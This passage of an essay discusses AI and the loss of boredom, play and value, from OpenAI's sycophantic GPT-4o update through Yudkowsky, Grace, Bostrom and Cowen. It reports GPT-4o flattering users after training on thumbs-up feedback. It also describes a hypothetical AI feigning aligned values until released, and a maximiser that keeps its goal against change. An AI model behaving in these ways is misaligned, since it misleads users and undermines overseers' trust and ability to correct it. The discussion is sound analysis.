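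The model did well on automatic tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up could be expected to do well on these measures, so the trial was a poor check on that part of the training. The only warning came from a few expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user data, and released the model.

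By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become supportive but disingenuous.

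Whether people prefer flattery depends on when they are asked. Users in the small test apparently preferred it, at least when judging one answer at a time. But OpenAI also says that sycophantic conversations can be unsettling and cause distress, and it decided to withdraw the update after only a weekend of wider use and user feedback. Neither post gives figures for how many people liked or disliked the new version, so the episode doesn't show what most users want.

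One reason for the difference may be that praise, like variety, is hard to judge from a single answer. A user who shows ChatGPT her business plan and hears that it is brilliant may well press thumbs-up. If she later learns that ChatGPT calls every plan brilliant, that compliment and any later ones become worthless to her. Her thumbs-up records her pleasure at the first reply but not the loss of a source of honest opinion.

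OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It also promised to let users choose between personalities, since no single default could suit everyone. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose reaction appears in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, welcomed its openness but thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide than thumbs-up data, but users could stay satisfied for years with an assistant that never told them when their plans wouldn't work.

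## Yudkowsky's future with boredom left out, and the dispute over how fragile value is

OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering chatbot within days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, worries about a system so powerful that nobody could withdraw it. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he argues that such a system could have nearly all of humanity's values, lack just one, and still create a future that people would think barely worth having. His argument runs roughly as follows:

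1. Human values have many parts, and there are several whose loss would by itself make the future almost worthless.
2. People have these values because of the particular way humans evolved. A mind with a different origin needn't share them.
3. A powerful optimiser arranges the world to suit the values it has, and has no reason to preserve anything else.
4. So if a powerful optimiser lacks one of the vital parts, the future it shapes will probably be worth very little, however well its other values match people's.

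Yudkowsky claims that some omissions would be fatal, not that all of them would. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and thinks success would look like that. He thinks failure would be dull, and his usual example is a *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns everything it can reach into them.

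A superintelligent machine built to make paperclips would keep that goal, although a common objection is that it would notice the goal was pointless and change it. The machine might well recognise that people find paperclips pointless. But it would choose every action, including a change to its own goals, by how many paperclips would result, and dropping the goal would result in fewer.

The best-known example in the essay is a mind with almost all of human value except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time. Yudkowsky also describes a mind that values people's favourite feelings but not the things those feelings are about. It would feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. A third mind, which values everything except conscious experience, would make real discoveries with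 nobody there to enjoy them. He says he isn't sure this last case is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

Yudkowsky states this conclusion in the essay more than he proves it. He says the full defence takes up about three quarters of the posts he had written for the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

### Exploring for gain and wanting a change

Yudkowsky's idea of boredom is more specific than a dislike of repetition. Nobody would want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but playing one level of *Super Mario Bros.* for ever should be boring, even if the colour of the pixels changed slightly each time. He suggests that an activity counts as new if it can still teach you something. This is close to Koster's theory that a game is fun while the player is learning. This kind of novelty is also hard to write into an objective, since a program that counted different screens would treat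 every recoloured version of the level as new.

Any agent that doesn't know which option is best has a practical reason to try different things. It can *exploit* the best option it has found or *explore* others that might be better. Suppose an agent has 1,000 evenings to fill. Option A is worth 8 every time. The agent has never tried option B, which has a 10% chance of being worth 10 every time and a 90% chance of being worth 5. If n evenings remain, trying B tonight and then sticking with the better option changes the expected total by

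0.1 × 2n − 0.9 × 3 = 0.2n − 2.7

compared with always choosing A. With 1,000 evenings left, the gain is 197.3, so the agent should try B. It will probably find that B is worth 5 and spend the other 999 evenings on A. With only 13 evenings left, it shouldn't try B at all.

Now suppose B is indeed worth 5, and the woman spending these evenings gets bored. An activity is worth 4 less to her if she also did it the night before.

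| Plan for 1,000 evenings | Total if repetition doesn't matter | Total for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| B once, then A every night | 7,997 | 4,005 |
| A and B on alternate nights | 6,500 | 6,500 |

An optimiser given full information about her tastes, except that she gets bored, will choose the first plan and predict that it will be much better for her. She would rather go back to B every other night, even though she knows it is worse than A and has nothing left to find out about it. The agent explored for one evening because it might gain something, but her wish for a change doesn't run out. This example understates real boredom, since most people would soon tire of alternating between the same two things.

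Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximiser to behave like the agent in the example. At first it would put a lot of effort into finding better ways to make paperclips. As discoveries became rarer and less useful, it would shift its effort from research to production, using the best method it knew over and over.

### Would a capable agent get bored anyway?

Some critics think boredom would arise by itself. Programs that pursue goals often fail by getting stuck on one thing, so a successful agent needs some tendency to move on. An agent that has to do science and build spaceships will need to keep trying new approaches. Even a paperclip maximiser would have interesting problems to solve, such as mastering fusion and taking planets apart. On this view, people evolved boredom because it was useful, and machines would acquire it through engineering or competition for the same reason.

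The critics are right that exploration can be useful for a very long time. If B got a new value every 100 evenings, with the same odds as before, trying it once in each period would bring an expected gain of 17.3, and the agent would keep trying it forever. But in nine periods out of ten it would spend one evening on B and 99 on A. The amount of variety depends on which choices bring the highest expected gain, which may have little to do with what anyone would enjoy.

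Yudkowsky's main reply is that an agent that explores only for gain will stop when there is nothing more to gain. It will also seek only the kinds of novelty that serve its goal, so a paperclip maximiser might try thousands of ways to refine metal without ever composing a song. And the agent doing the exploring needn't be the one having the experiences. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game for ever, while unconscious machines search for a better one.

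Nobody knows how long the useful discoveries would last. Rival agents might keep each other inventive, though, like the two cafés, they would protect only the kinds of variety that helped them compete. Yudkowsky's reply shows that human boredom doesn't follow from capability alone, but it doesn't establish his stronger claim that the vast majority of possible agents would spend most of their time repeating themselves. That depends on how often their circumstances change and how much there is to find.

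### Is a repeated perfect moment worthless?

In Yudkowsky's example, the mind that replays its superb experience never gets bored and enjoys the billionth repeat as much as the first. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself, would call this an excellent future. Even someone who isn't a hedonist may think it much better than a universe of paperclips.

People also vary in how much novelty they want. Some happily play the same racing game thousands of times. They may be noticing finer details each time, or enjoying playing with friends whose moves they can't predict. But someone who plays the same album every evening may not be looking for anything new.

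Yudkowsky answers that people care about things other than their own feelings. Someone in love wants the other person to exist, and wouldn't accept a perfect imitation even if she would never find out. The same issue comes up with the idea of changing people so they can't get bored. *Against Against Boredom*, a discussion of that idea on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that such a change "optimizes for our feelings and not our well being". It also includes the simpler suggestion of leaving boredom alone and filling the world with interesting things.

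The boredom example therefore won't persuade everyone. But the argument requires only that one part of human value be vital, and a reader who doesn't mind repetition can substitute consciousness for boredom. Even a hedonist would see little value in a universe of machines that make discoveries but feel nothing.

### Fun theory

If boredom is worth keeping, someone has to work out what would keep people interested for a very long time. Yudkowsky calls this *fun theory*, which LessWrong's reference page of the same name defines as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. In an earlier web page, also titled *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) asked whether eternal life would be boring and whether fun requires danger. He later condensed his proposals into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for imagining a world where people would like to live.

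One proposal is to keep real challenges. Yudkowsky reasons that if people played video games to collect gold and points, an easier game would always be better, and the best would be a screen showing "YOU WIN". Since hardly anyone would want to play that, he thinks a good future would clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges, rather than get rid of work altogether. He doesn't apply this to every problem, and thinks researchers should accept a cure for cancer if offered one, however much they were enjoying the search.

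He also thinks people should go on learning. Learning is fun, but it leaves less fun for later, because nobody can make the same discovery twice. Cleverer people get bored sooner, though they can also take on problems they couldn't have understood before. Yudkowsky therefore wants people to become more intelligent over their very long lives, but slowly enough to get used to it. On the 2002 page, he asked whether each equal increase in fun would require exponentially more intelligence. If so, people might run short of new things to enjoy long before they had tried everything possible.

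Yudkowsky also proposes that people should do things by their own strength. Hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and played music on flutes they had made. Imagined utopias tend to offer increasingly powerful buttons that their users understand less and less. He would rather ask what the inhabitants could do with their own bodies and brains, or with tools they know how to build. He adds that offering a way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to people who refuse the offer. This may be overstated, since plenty of climbers enjoy mountains that have cable cars.

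Yudkowsky didn't test any of these proposals, but some fit the evidence from writing and walking. Hosanagar and Ahn's students were less satisfied when they could only approve the AI's stories than when they supplied the ideas themselves. Yudkowsky also advises futurists to imagine an ordinary day after people have got used to utopia, rather than the moment they hear the good news. Etkin's participants expected a step count to make walking more enjoyable, but it made walking less enjoyable.

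The list also shows how hard it would be to write down everything people value. After 31 entries, Yudkowsky mentions that he didn't happen to write about humour, though he says a world without laughter would be sad.

### Soares on a life without problems

Nate Soares, who later wrote a book about AI risk with Yudkowsky, often tells people that most of the world's problems would be easier to solve with superintelligent friends, and they often reply that a life without problems sounds terrible. In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, he agrees completely and says an AI could destroy the value of the future by solving everyone's problems in a way that "sucks all the joy and meaning out of life".

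The future Yudkowsky wants would leave people with real decisions, obstacles to overcome and the chance to fail. There would be no senseless death, and nobody would suffer something horrific and irreversible because of a moment's carelessness. There would be much more laughter, but only from healthy people with something to laugh about, not from recordings played over loudspeakers.

Soares doesn't think designers should give an AI a list of what is good, even one written by the best living philosophers, because the philosophers haven't got it exactly right. He hopes instead people can point to the things they love, admit they can't describe them fully, and build an AI that comes to care about those things too, though he doesn't explain how.

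He also doesn't want anyone to try it with the first powerful systems. He thinks those should perform some minimal task that ends the most dangerous period and gives people time to learn how to build the friendlier kind. This order makes sense if the first systems do little else. But if companies sell them to the public for everyday use, as they do with today's chatbots, the systems will start removing people's problems before anyone has worked out which ones to leave.

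One reader of the post suggested that a superintelligence should think like a game developer. It would learn each person's goals and how difficult she would like them to be, then adjust the world so that she could reach them with an effort she would find satisfying. In his laws, by contrast, Yudkowsky wants people to make their own destinies, and suggests giving everyone the same stable rules instead of optimising each person's life. An AI that adjusted the difficulty for each person would also need a measure of satisfying effort, which would be another proxy.

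### How large an error would be fatal?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk [existential risk] case* (2022) that an AI without boredom might do something awful, but she doubts that a trained AI would end up without it. She compares human values to a human face. A child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, and the result won't look much like a face, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave it out. She includes eight computer-generated faces as examples, which she didn't select for quality.

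She thinks people would forget boredom if they were writing down human values from memory. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now that machines learn from examples. Soares also rejects relying on a written list, but the two disagree about how well learning is likely to work.

Grace thinks that trained systems are more likely to get the proportions slightly wrong, for example by valuing satisfaction a little too much compared with joy. She can't think of a slight difference like this that would be a disaster. She argues that some error must be tolerable because people's values differ too. If an AI's values fell within the human range, a future under its control might be no worse than one under another person's control. The important question is therefore how close an AI's values have to be to human values, and nobody knows the answer.

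The mathematical models partly support both sides of the dispute over how fragile value is. The recommender performed well with a small error in its weights but not with a large one. Cross and colleagues found that objectives could be almost entirely right and still disastrous, but they built those objectives by hand.

Similar values can also lead to very different futures if the people who hold them have enough power. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a Christian. Today both might work to reduce poverty. With far more control over the world, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient systems for producing pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might see the other's future as a terrible loss. The page quotes the philosopher Joe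 Carlsmith, who says human value systems mostly agree within a limited range of familiar cases. If so, Grace is wrong to take comfort from the range of human values, though powerful humans would be a danger for the same reason as AI. People might also largely agree if they thought about their values for long enough.

*Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* suggests another way value could be less fragile. Perhaps only a few human values "scale", meaning that people would still want more of what they value even with vast resources to spend. If so, an AI with just those few values might give people almost everything they want. The universe needn't be dull, because simple values can have complicated outcomes. But the essay leaves open whether human values are like this, and the suggestion would help with boredom only if the desire for novelty were one of those few values or came with one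 of them.

### Typical faces and highest-scoring faces

Grace's comparison works best for AI systems that imitate. An image generator produces faces like those in its training data, and those faces have noses. A system that imitated people's ordinary choices would probably also pick up their habit of getting bored. A maximiser instead searches for whatever scores highest by the standard it has learned, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

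Gao and colleagues' small reward models were reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation. A face generator's good record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a machine searched all possible images for the most face-like one.

Grace also replies that future AI systems may not be maximisers. No physical machine can maximise a goal perfectly, because the calculations would be impossible, and she thinks many useful systems will fall far short. She imagines one that makes business plans for Walmart as a good manager would, without trying to rearrange the universe for Walmart's benefit. Companies also have a reason to avoid systems that pursue goals so relentlessly that they cause expensive accidents. But she concedes that companies will probably choose systems that are more goal-directed than is best for society, since other people will bear some of the harm.

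Yudkowsky and Grace could agree about human values and still disagree about the danger, which depends on two conditions that the phrase "value is fragile" leaves out. A wrong objective does more damage the harder a system pursues it, and less if people can correct it along the way.

### Knowing what people value and pursuing it

Grace wrote three months before ChatGPT appeared. Some people now go further than she did and argue that language models already represent human values well. A chatbot can explain why endlessly repeating one perfect evening would make a poor life, and it would probably mention boredom without being prompted. This is a real change from the situation Yudkowsky had in mind, in which programmers might leave out something they had never managed to put into words.

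The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from pursuing it. A con artist may understand exactly what her victim cares about and use that knowledge to rob him. A paperclip maximiser that had to deal with people would also benefit from understanding their boredom. Grace herself raises a version of this problem when she says that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the desired values until someone lets it loose. If that can happen, she says, its real goals could be almost anything.

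Language models already show a milder gap between what they can describe and what they do. For example, they could describe an even spread over several options but nearly always gave the same one. This shows that a system's correct description of human values is weak evidence about how it will behave, though it isn't evidence that the system has hostile goals.

Still, the knowledge is useful. Soares wanted to be able to point at things he couldn't describe, and developers could do this with a model that already recognises them. They could use one model to judge whether another's plans would leave people bored. But that judgement would then become a score, and a strong enough optimiser might find plans that scored well but that people would hate.

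Soares still sees goodness as "a narrow target", a phrase from the topic list for *EP 327* of Jim Rutt's podcast, in which Rutt interviewed him about his book with Yudkowsky. But an AI might not have to hit the target at the first attempt if it respected people's wish to stay in control. It would ask before doing anything drastic that they couldn't undo, and they could tell it what it had missed. For this to work, the AI would have to keep asking, and people would have to recognise bad proposals. Almost anyone would refuse to spend eternity repeating the same evening, but it would be harder to refuse a slightly more convenient life every year, even if each year also contained a little less to do.

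## Bostrom's two futures: all work and no fun, and nothing left that needs doing

Play could disappear from the future even if nobody builds a powerful machine with the wrong values. For example, minds could compete so hard that they have time only for work, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he considered the opposite case, in which machines do everything so well that people no longer need to do anything.

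### How competition could remove play

Bostrom's 2004 scenario involves software minds that can be copied and edited. One kind is an *upload* or *emulation*, a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as the person would. Children need years of care and training, but a copied upload can start work at once. The economist Robin Hanson (1994) pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* that the upload population could therefore grow as fast as factories could build computers to run it.

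Play uses time and computing power that a mind could have spent earning money for more copies. Suppose running a mind for a year costs 1 unit, copying it costs another, and a mind that works all the time earns 1.5. After running costs, it can pay for half a copy, so a group of these workers grows by 50% a year. Minds that play for a tenth of their time earn 1.35, so their group grows by 35%. If players outnumber full-time workers by 99 to 1 at the start, their share changes as follows.

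| Year | Share of minds that play |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 25 | 88% |
| 50 | 34% |
| 75 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.3% |

So far the players' share of the population has fallen, but their numbers are still growing. Once competition between copies pushes the full-time wage down to 1 unit, just enough to keep a mind running, a mind that plays for a tenth of its time earns 0.9 and can't pay for its own computer, so play disappears from this economy even if every mind in it would like to keep playing.

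Hanson explains how wages could fall that far. An uploaded contract lawyer might agree to be copied if she thought the copy's life would be worth living on the wages it could earn. Even if many uploads refused, a few who accepted would be enough, because they would keep making copies until wages fell close to the lowest that any one of them would work for. A large fraction of all contract lawyers could then be copies of one person, which would drastically reduce their collective variety. Hanson thinks copies might do worse in trades that depend on creativity, because they would all think alike.

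Bostrom thinks play has lasted so far because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Being funny or dancing well, for example, may have shown potential mates and allies that someone was clever and healthy. Hanson similarly suggests that people value leisure, adventure and friendship because those values suited the conditions their ancestors lived in. Software minds would live in very different conditions. An employer could judge an uploaded mind's intelligence from its records, or perhaps its code, so the upload wouldn't need to show it by being funny. Bostrom fears that the most successful minds might do nothing but drab, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

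Competition might preserve some play if rest or games made minds work better. If playing for a tenth of the time made the remaining hours 12% more productive, the players in the example would earn slightly more than the workers and eventually outnumber them. But only the kinds of play that raised output would survive, and somebody might edit the minds to get the same benefit without the games.

### Why Bostrom proposes coordination

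Minds that love play can't protect it just by continuing to play, because minds that never play will outgrow them. Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards. In the example, a 10% tax on the earnings of minds that never play would remove their advantage. The tax would have to apply everywhere, since one untaxed group could outgrow all the others. Bostrom therefore thinks preventing the loss of play might require a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top. A singleton could be a democracy or a dictatorship.

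A less drastic proposal appears in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One reader suggests treating all the copies of a person as a single citizen, with one vote and one basic income. Anyone could make copies but would have to support them, so a family that copied itself too often would impoverish only itself. Another reader replies that families who spent their money on enjoyment would have to defend it against families who spent theirs on competing. The proposal still needs a singleton, because it assumes that someone can enforce the law against every family.

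A world authority would also be dangerous, because no rival could replace it if it became tyrannical or protected the wrong things. A baseball league writes rules for its teams too, but fans can watch another sport if the league ruins the game.

### Would the workers enjoy it?

Hanson takes a much more favourable view of a world full of hard-working uploads. He expects most of them to value life even when it is hard or short, because minds with that attitude would make more copies of themselves. He also expects total wealth to rise, so he would rather accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than delay or segregate them.

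The emulations in Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, earn near-subsistence wages and work most of the time, and most are temporary copies deleted after a short task. He tells readers who find such wages frightening that almost all humans lived on them until a few hundred years ago. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who would reject these descendants to parents thinking of disowning a child. He says they should first look closely at the emulations' lives, including what the emulations enjoy and take pride in, though he accepts that some people may still reject them afterwards.

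Bostrom is closer to Hanson on this question than the phrase "all work and no fun" suggests. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2017) warns against judging an emulation's life by how a human would feel about working constantly and never seeing loved ones. Employers might choose to copy people who like working, and emulations wouldn't suffer injuries. Their happiness would depend partly on whether it made them better workers.

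Hanson's critics think competition would remove more than he expects. One critic, writing on Econlib, asks why employers, with so many people to choose from, wouldn't copy the most robot-like workaholics, who have little personal life and never complain. In the reading group, one commenter argues that even poor emulations could live without pain, hunger or cold, in virtual surroundings that would look luxurious to us. Another replies that emulations who cared about their surroundings would lose out to those who thought only about their jobs.

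The lawyer's consent gives her copies limited protection. She agrees only to copies whose lives she thinks worth living, but wages fall towards the lowest that any lawyer will accept, so the least demanding lawyer sets the standard for everyone. If that lawyer loves contract law, the result could be a world with a great deal of enjoyment but almost no play or variety. A hedonist might approve of that world, and also of Yudkowsky's endlessly repeated perfect experience. *Superintelligence* also raises the possibility that the most productive minds will not be conscious, in which case competition would lead to the world without experience that Yudkowsky warned about.

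### Economies and cultures that no longer need people

People could lose their influence through competition even without uploads. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and about 60% of its output pays for labour. Someone can reliably buy a coffee because she earns money and because thousands of other people earn money by growing, shipping and serving it.

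If AI replaced most of that labour, people would lose their main source of income unless governments redistributed wealth on an unprecedented scale. Markets would then do much less to protect the pleasures those people used to pay for.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two versions of this future. In the milder one, people remain well off through investments or a basic income, but a growing share of the economy serves AI systems. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable. Entertainment might still be plentiful, since computing would be cheap, and people who couldn't afford enough food might still be able to spend their time in virtual worlds populated by AI characters.

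The argument about culture is similar. Songs, customs and beliefs compete for attention, and the ones that spread aren't always good for people. But culture has always needed people to pass it on, so a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems create, choose and pass on most culture, harmful ideas could keep spreading even if they ruined the people who held them. AI systems could also find human weaknesses faster than societies learn to guard against them, and produce entertainment much harder to put down than today's feeds.

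People could lose control of the direction of human culture even if it survived. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possibility to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence on the countries around them. Human music and games might similarly flourish while most of what shaped the future happened outside them.

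This argument is about incentives and doesn't give a probability that any of this will happen. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios like this one, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues don't think people would be helpless, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### When machines do everything better

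Suppose someone finds such a plan, and people stay safe, rich and in charge. On his page for *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom compares them to a greyhound that has caught the mechanical lure, and asks what the dog would do with it.

In a review of Bostrom's book, the philosopher Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom separates two kinds of redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, people no longer need jobs. Bostrom thinks a good leisure culture could largely solve this problem by teaching people to enjoy things like art, sport, nature and conversation. In *deep redundancy*, people also lose the practical reasons for most of what they do outside work. A retired woman today can run to stay healthy, study Spanish to talk to her neighbours and look after her grandchildren. In a deep utopia, tiny robots could exercise her body while she slept and an AI could write Spanish into her brain. The Economist's *If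 AI advances mean machines can do the work* adds that AI might be better than people at parenting.

Bostrom calls this condition *post-instrumental*, because people's efforts are no longer useful for getting anything else. He thinks a life could still contain:

- Pleasure, possibly far more intense than anyone feels today.
- Rich experiences, such as beautiful scenery, great art and scientific truths that machines have already discovered.
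- Activities that people find absorbing in themselves, whether or not they are useful. Smith, a blogger who reviewed the book, mentions Bostrom's friend who takes an interest in so many subjects that he never seems bored.
- *Artificial purpose*, which comes from goals and challenges that people or AI systems have set up to give people something to strive for.
- Ties to other people and to traditions, such as playing for a team one's community cares about or keeping a promise to a grandmother.

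Bostrom doesn't think all of these would run out. Someone might exhaust what interests her in Shakespeare after decades of study, but a cup of tea on her 200th birthday could be as good as one she drank a century earlier. Yudkowsky's fun theory puts much more weight on learning and new challenges. Each could be right about different pleasures.

### Suits and the case for games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already argued that artificial purposes could fill most of a life. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game, in brief, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants to get a ball into a hole, a goal that makes sense outside the game. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there, and the golfer accepts them because they make golf possible. Someone who walks to work because her car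 has broken down also uses a slow method, but she isn't playing a game.

Suits imagined a utopia where people had everything they wanted and asked what they would do all day. A man who missed carpentry could build a house by hand, though he could have a perfect one by asking for it. Suits would count this as a game because the man would be choosing the harder method for the sake of building. The same would apply to a scientist who refused to look up a known answer. Suits concluded that playing games would be the core of life in utopia.

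This conclusion is less surprising given his definition, which makes almost any effort a game once the effort is unnecessary. Someone who makes bread by hand despite owning a bread machine is playing a game too. But the definition doesn't cover everything that would be left, since people who drink tea or watch a sunset aren't trying to overcome anything. Suits also recognised that many people might find life not worth living if they believed they were only playing games.

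### Are chosen obstacles enough when help is always at hand?

Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that people already climb Everest the hard way, although they could hire a helicopter to the top. They also still play chess, though computers have been far better at it for decades.

An easier way up matters more if danger is part of the appeal, because a climber who could ask a machine to lift her out of any crevasse would never be in real peril. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia doesn't apply and no machine would come to the rescue. Alexander likes this idea but asks what should happen if a dying climber changes her mind and begs for help. Rescuing her would mean the risk was never real, but refusing would mean utopia lets people die for sport. Most games are hard without being dangerous, though, and having help always available would remove only the danger.

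Alexander also worries that contests would lose their uncertainty. If scientists could predict exactly how much a person could lift after a year of the best possible training, a weightlifting contest would reveal little except who had missed training. In a world of robot bodies, the richest competitor could buy the win, and it would be hard to say which advantages were unfair. Team sports would be harder to predict. His objection applies more to contests meant to find out who has the most talent than to games people play because they like making the moves. Players could also agree not to look at the forecast, as people avoid hearing the score of a match they have recorded.

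Games do worst at making people feel needed. Alexander describes Bostrom's suggestion that one person could arrange to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb really will help somebody, but Alexander finds this gimmicky. A goalkeeper whose town cares about the match is a more natural case, because her team needs her and the rules keep machines out of the goal. But being needed in this way won't satisfy somebody who wanted to cure a disease.

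According to Hammerton, Bostrom accepts that this person would lose something on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life. Metz thinks a fully meaningful life must be directed towards what is good in a way that produces value. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around us, which a deep utopia would make easier. Hammerton replies that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory allows a meaningful life in utopia, and that he doesn't properly defend that theory against its rivals or explain how to weigh immense pleasure against a loss of meaning.

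### Giving people a feeling of purpose

A society with enough control over the brain could avoid these arguments by altering people so that whatever they did felt purposeful. Bostrom assumes that human nature would be fully malleable. Alexander writes that deep utopians could combine the joy of a child's birth, the excitement of a scientific discovery and a sense of profound meaning. If great art stopped interesting them, they could change what they found interesting. The Independent quotes a less attractive description from the book, in which people become "pleasure blobs", passive and artificially contented minds.

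Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether this would solve the problem. One argued that purposelessness is only a feeling, so engineers could design future minds never to have it. Another compared such minds to Nietzsche's Last Man, who is content and no longer strives, and said they would have suppressed everything in themselves that might object. Medicine offers some support for the first reader's view. A doctor with depression may feel that her work is pointless even though it saves lives, and treatment that restores her sense of purpose makes her feelings more accurate.

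In a deep utopia, people who feel useless might be right. Changing a woman's brain solves her problem if she is unhappy only because she is bored, but if she is unhappy because nobody needs her, the treatment just stops her noticing that. It may still be kind if she asks for it and can reverse it. But a system that optimised people's reported sense of purpose would have a reason to use the treatment on everyone, because it would be easier than finding them something worthwhile to do.

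### Whose utopia, and when?

Some reviewers think Bostrom's questions reflect his own time and culture. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson says the book mostly concerns people like its author, whom he calls "leftist academics in rich Western societies". It contains little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which mattered greatly to many people in the past. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) points out that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. The reviewer thinks this is a stronger answer than Bostrom's main arguments and can't see why the book treats it so briefly. Agatonović's (2025) article on the book gives more weight to the loss of work, through which people have traditionally developed and expressed themselves.

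Hanson also doubts that creatures like us would stay rich, peaceful and in control for long in a world of much more capable minds. If he is right, competition is a more pressing danger than having nothing to do. Hammerton reports that Bostrom answers such doubts by saying people may soon face important choices about the future they want and should think about them in advance. Imagining extreme conditions can also reveal what people value now. Alexander still wishes Bostrom had written a story set in his utopia, because Alexander isn't sure he could write a convincing one himself.

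The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to have too much meaning for a long time, not too little. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind on 8 July, Cowen (2026) said that people would be "drenched in meaning" because they would have to rebuild every human institution around AI. He thinks that would take longer than a year or two, since the United States needed 40 years to make the best use of electricity. He also expects audiences to go on caring that a human wrote a book or sang a love song. A machine could write a better song but couldn't supply a human singer's life story.

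Cowen didn't mention Bostrom, and they could both be right, because Cowen was describing the next few decades and Bostrom a time when the rebuilding is over. But meaning isn't the same as enjoyment, and Cowen himself expects exhaustion. He says AI has made him busier, and that if he were 18 he would feel he had to work hard to avoid falling behind. He is unusually keen on AI, so his experience may not be typical, but it resembles that of the employees Ranganathan and Ye studied.

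Cowen does expect more leisure eventually. In the 1930s John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week, but people took much of their extra leisure as longer retirements instead. Cowen expects AI to exaggerate this pattern, with years of intense work followed by years of rest. At 64, he doubts he will live to see those years of rest unless AI greatly extends his life.

Cowen's reason for working hard now resembles the pressure on Bostrom's software minds, since in both cases anyone who stops to play loses ground to those who don't. Unlike software minds on subsistence wages, people can retire on their savings. Cowen guesses, without claiming any technical basis, that AI progress will eventually stop accelerating, and he says life may not slow down until it does. If progress keeps accelerating, the reason for putting off leisure this year will apply again next year.
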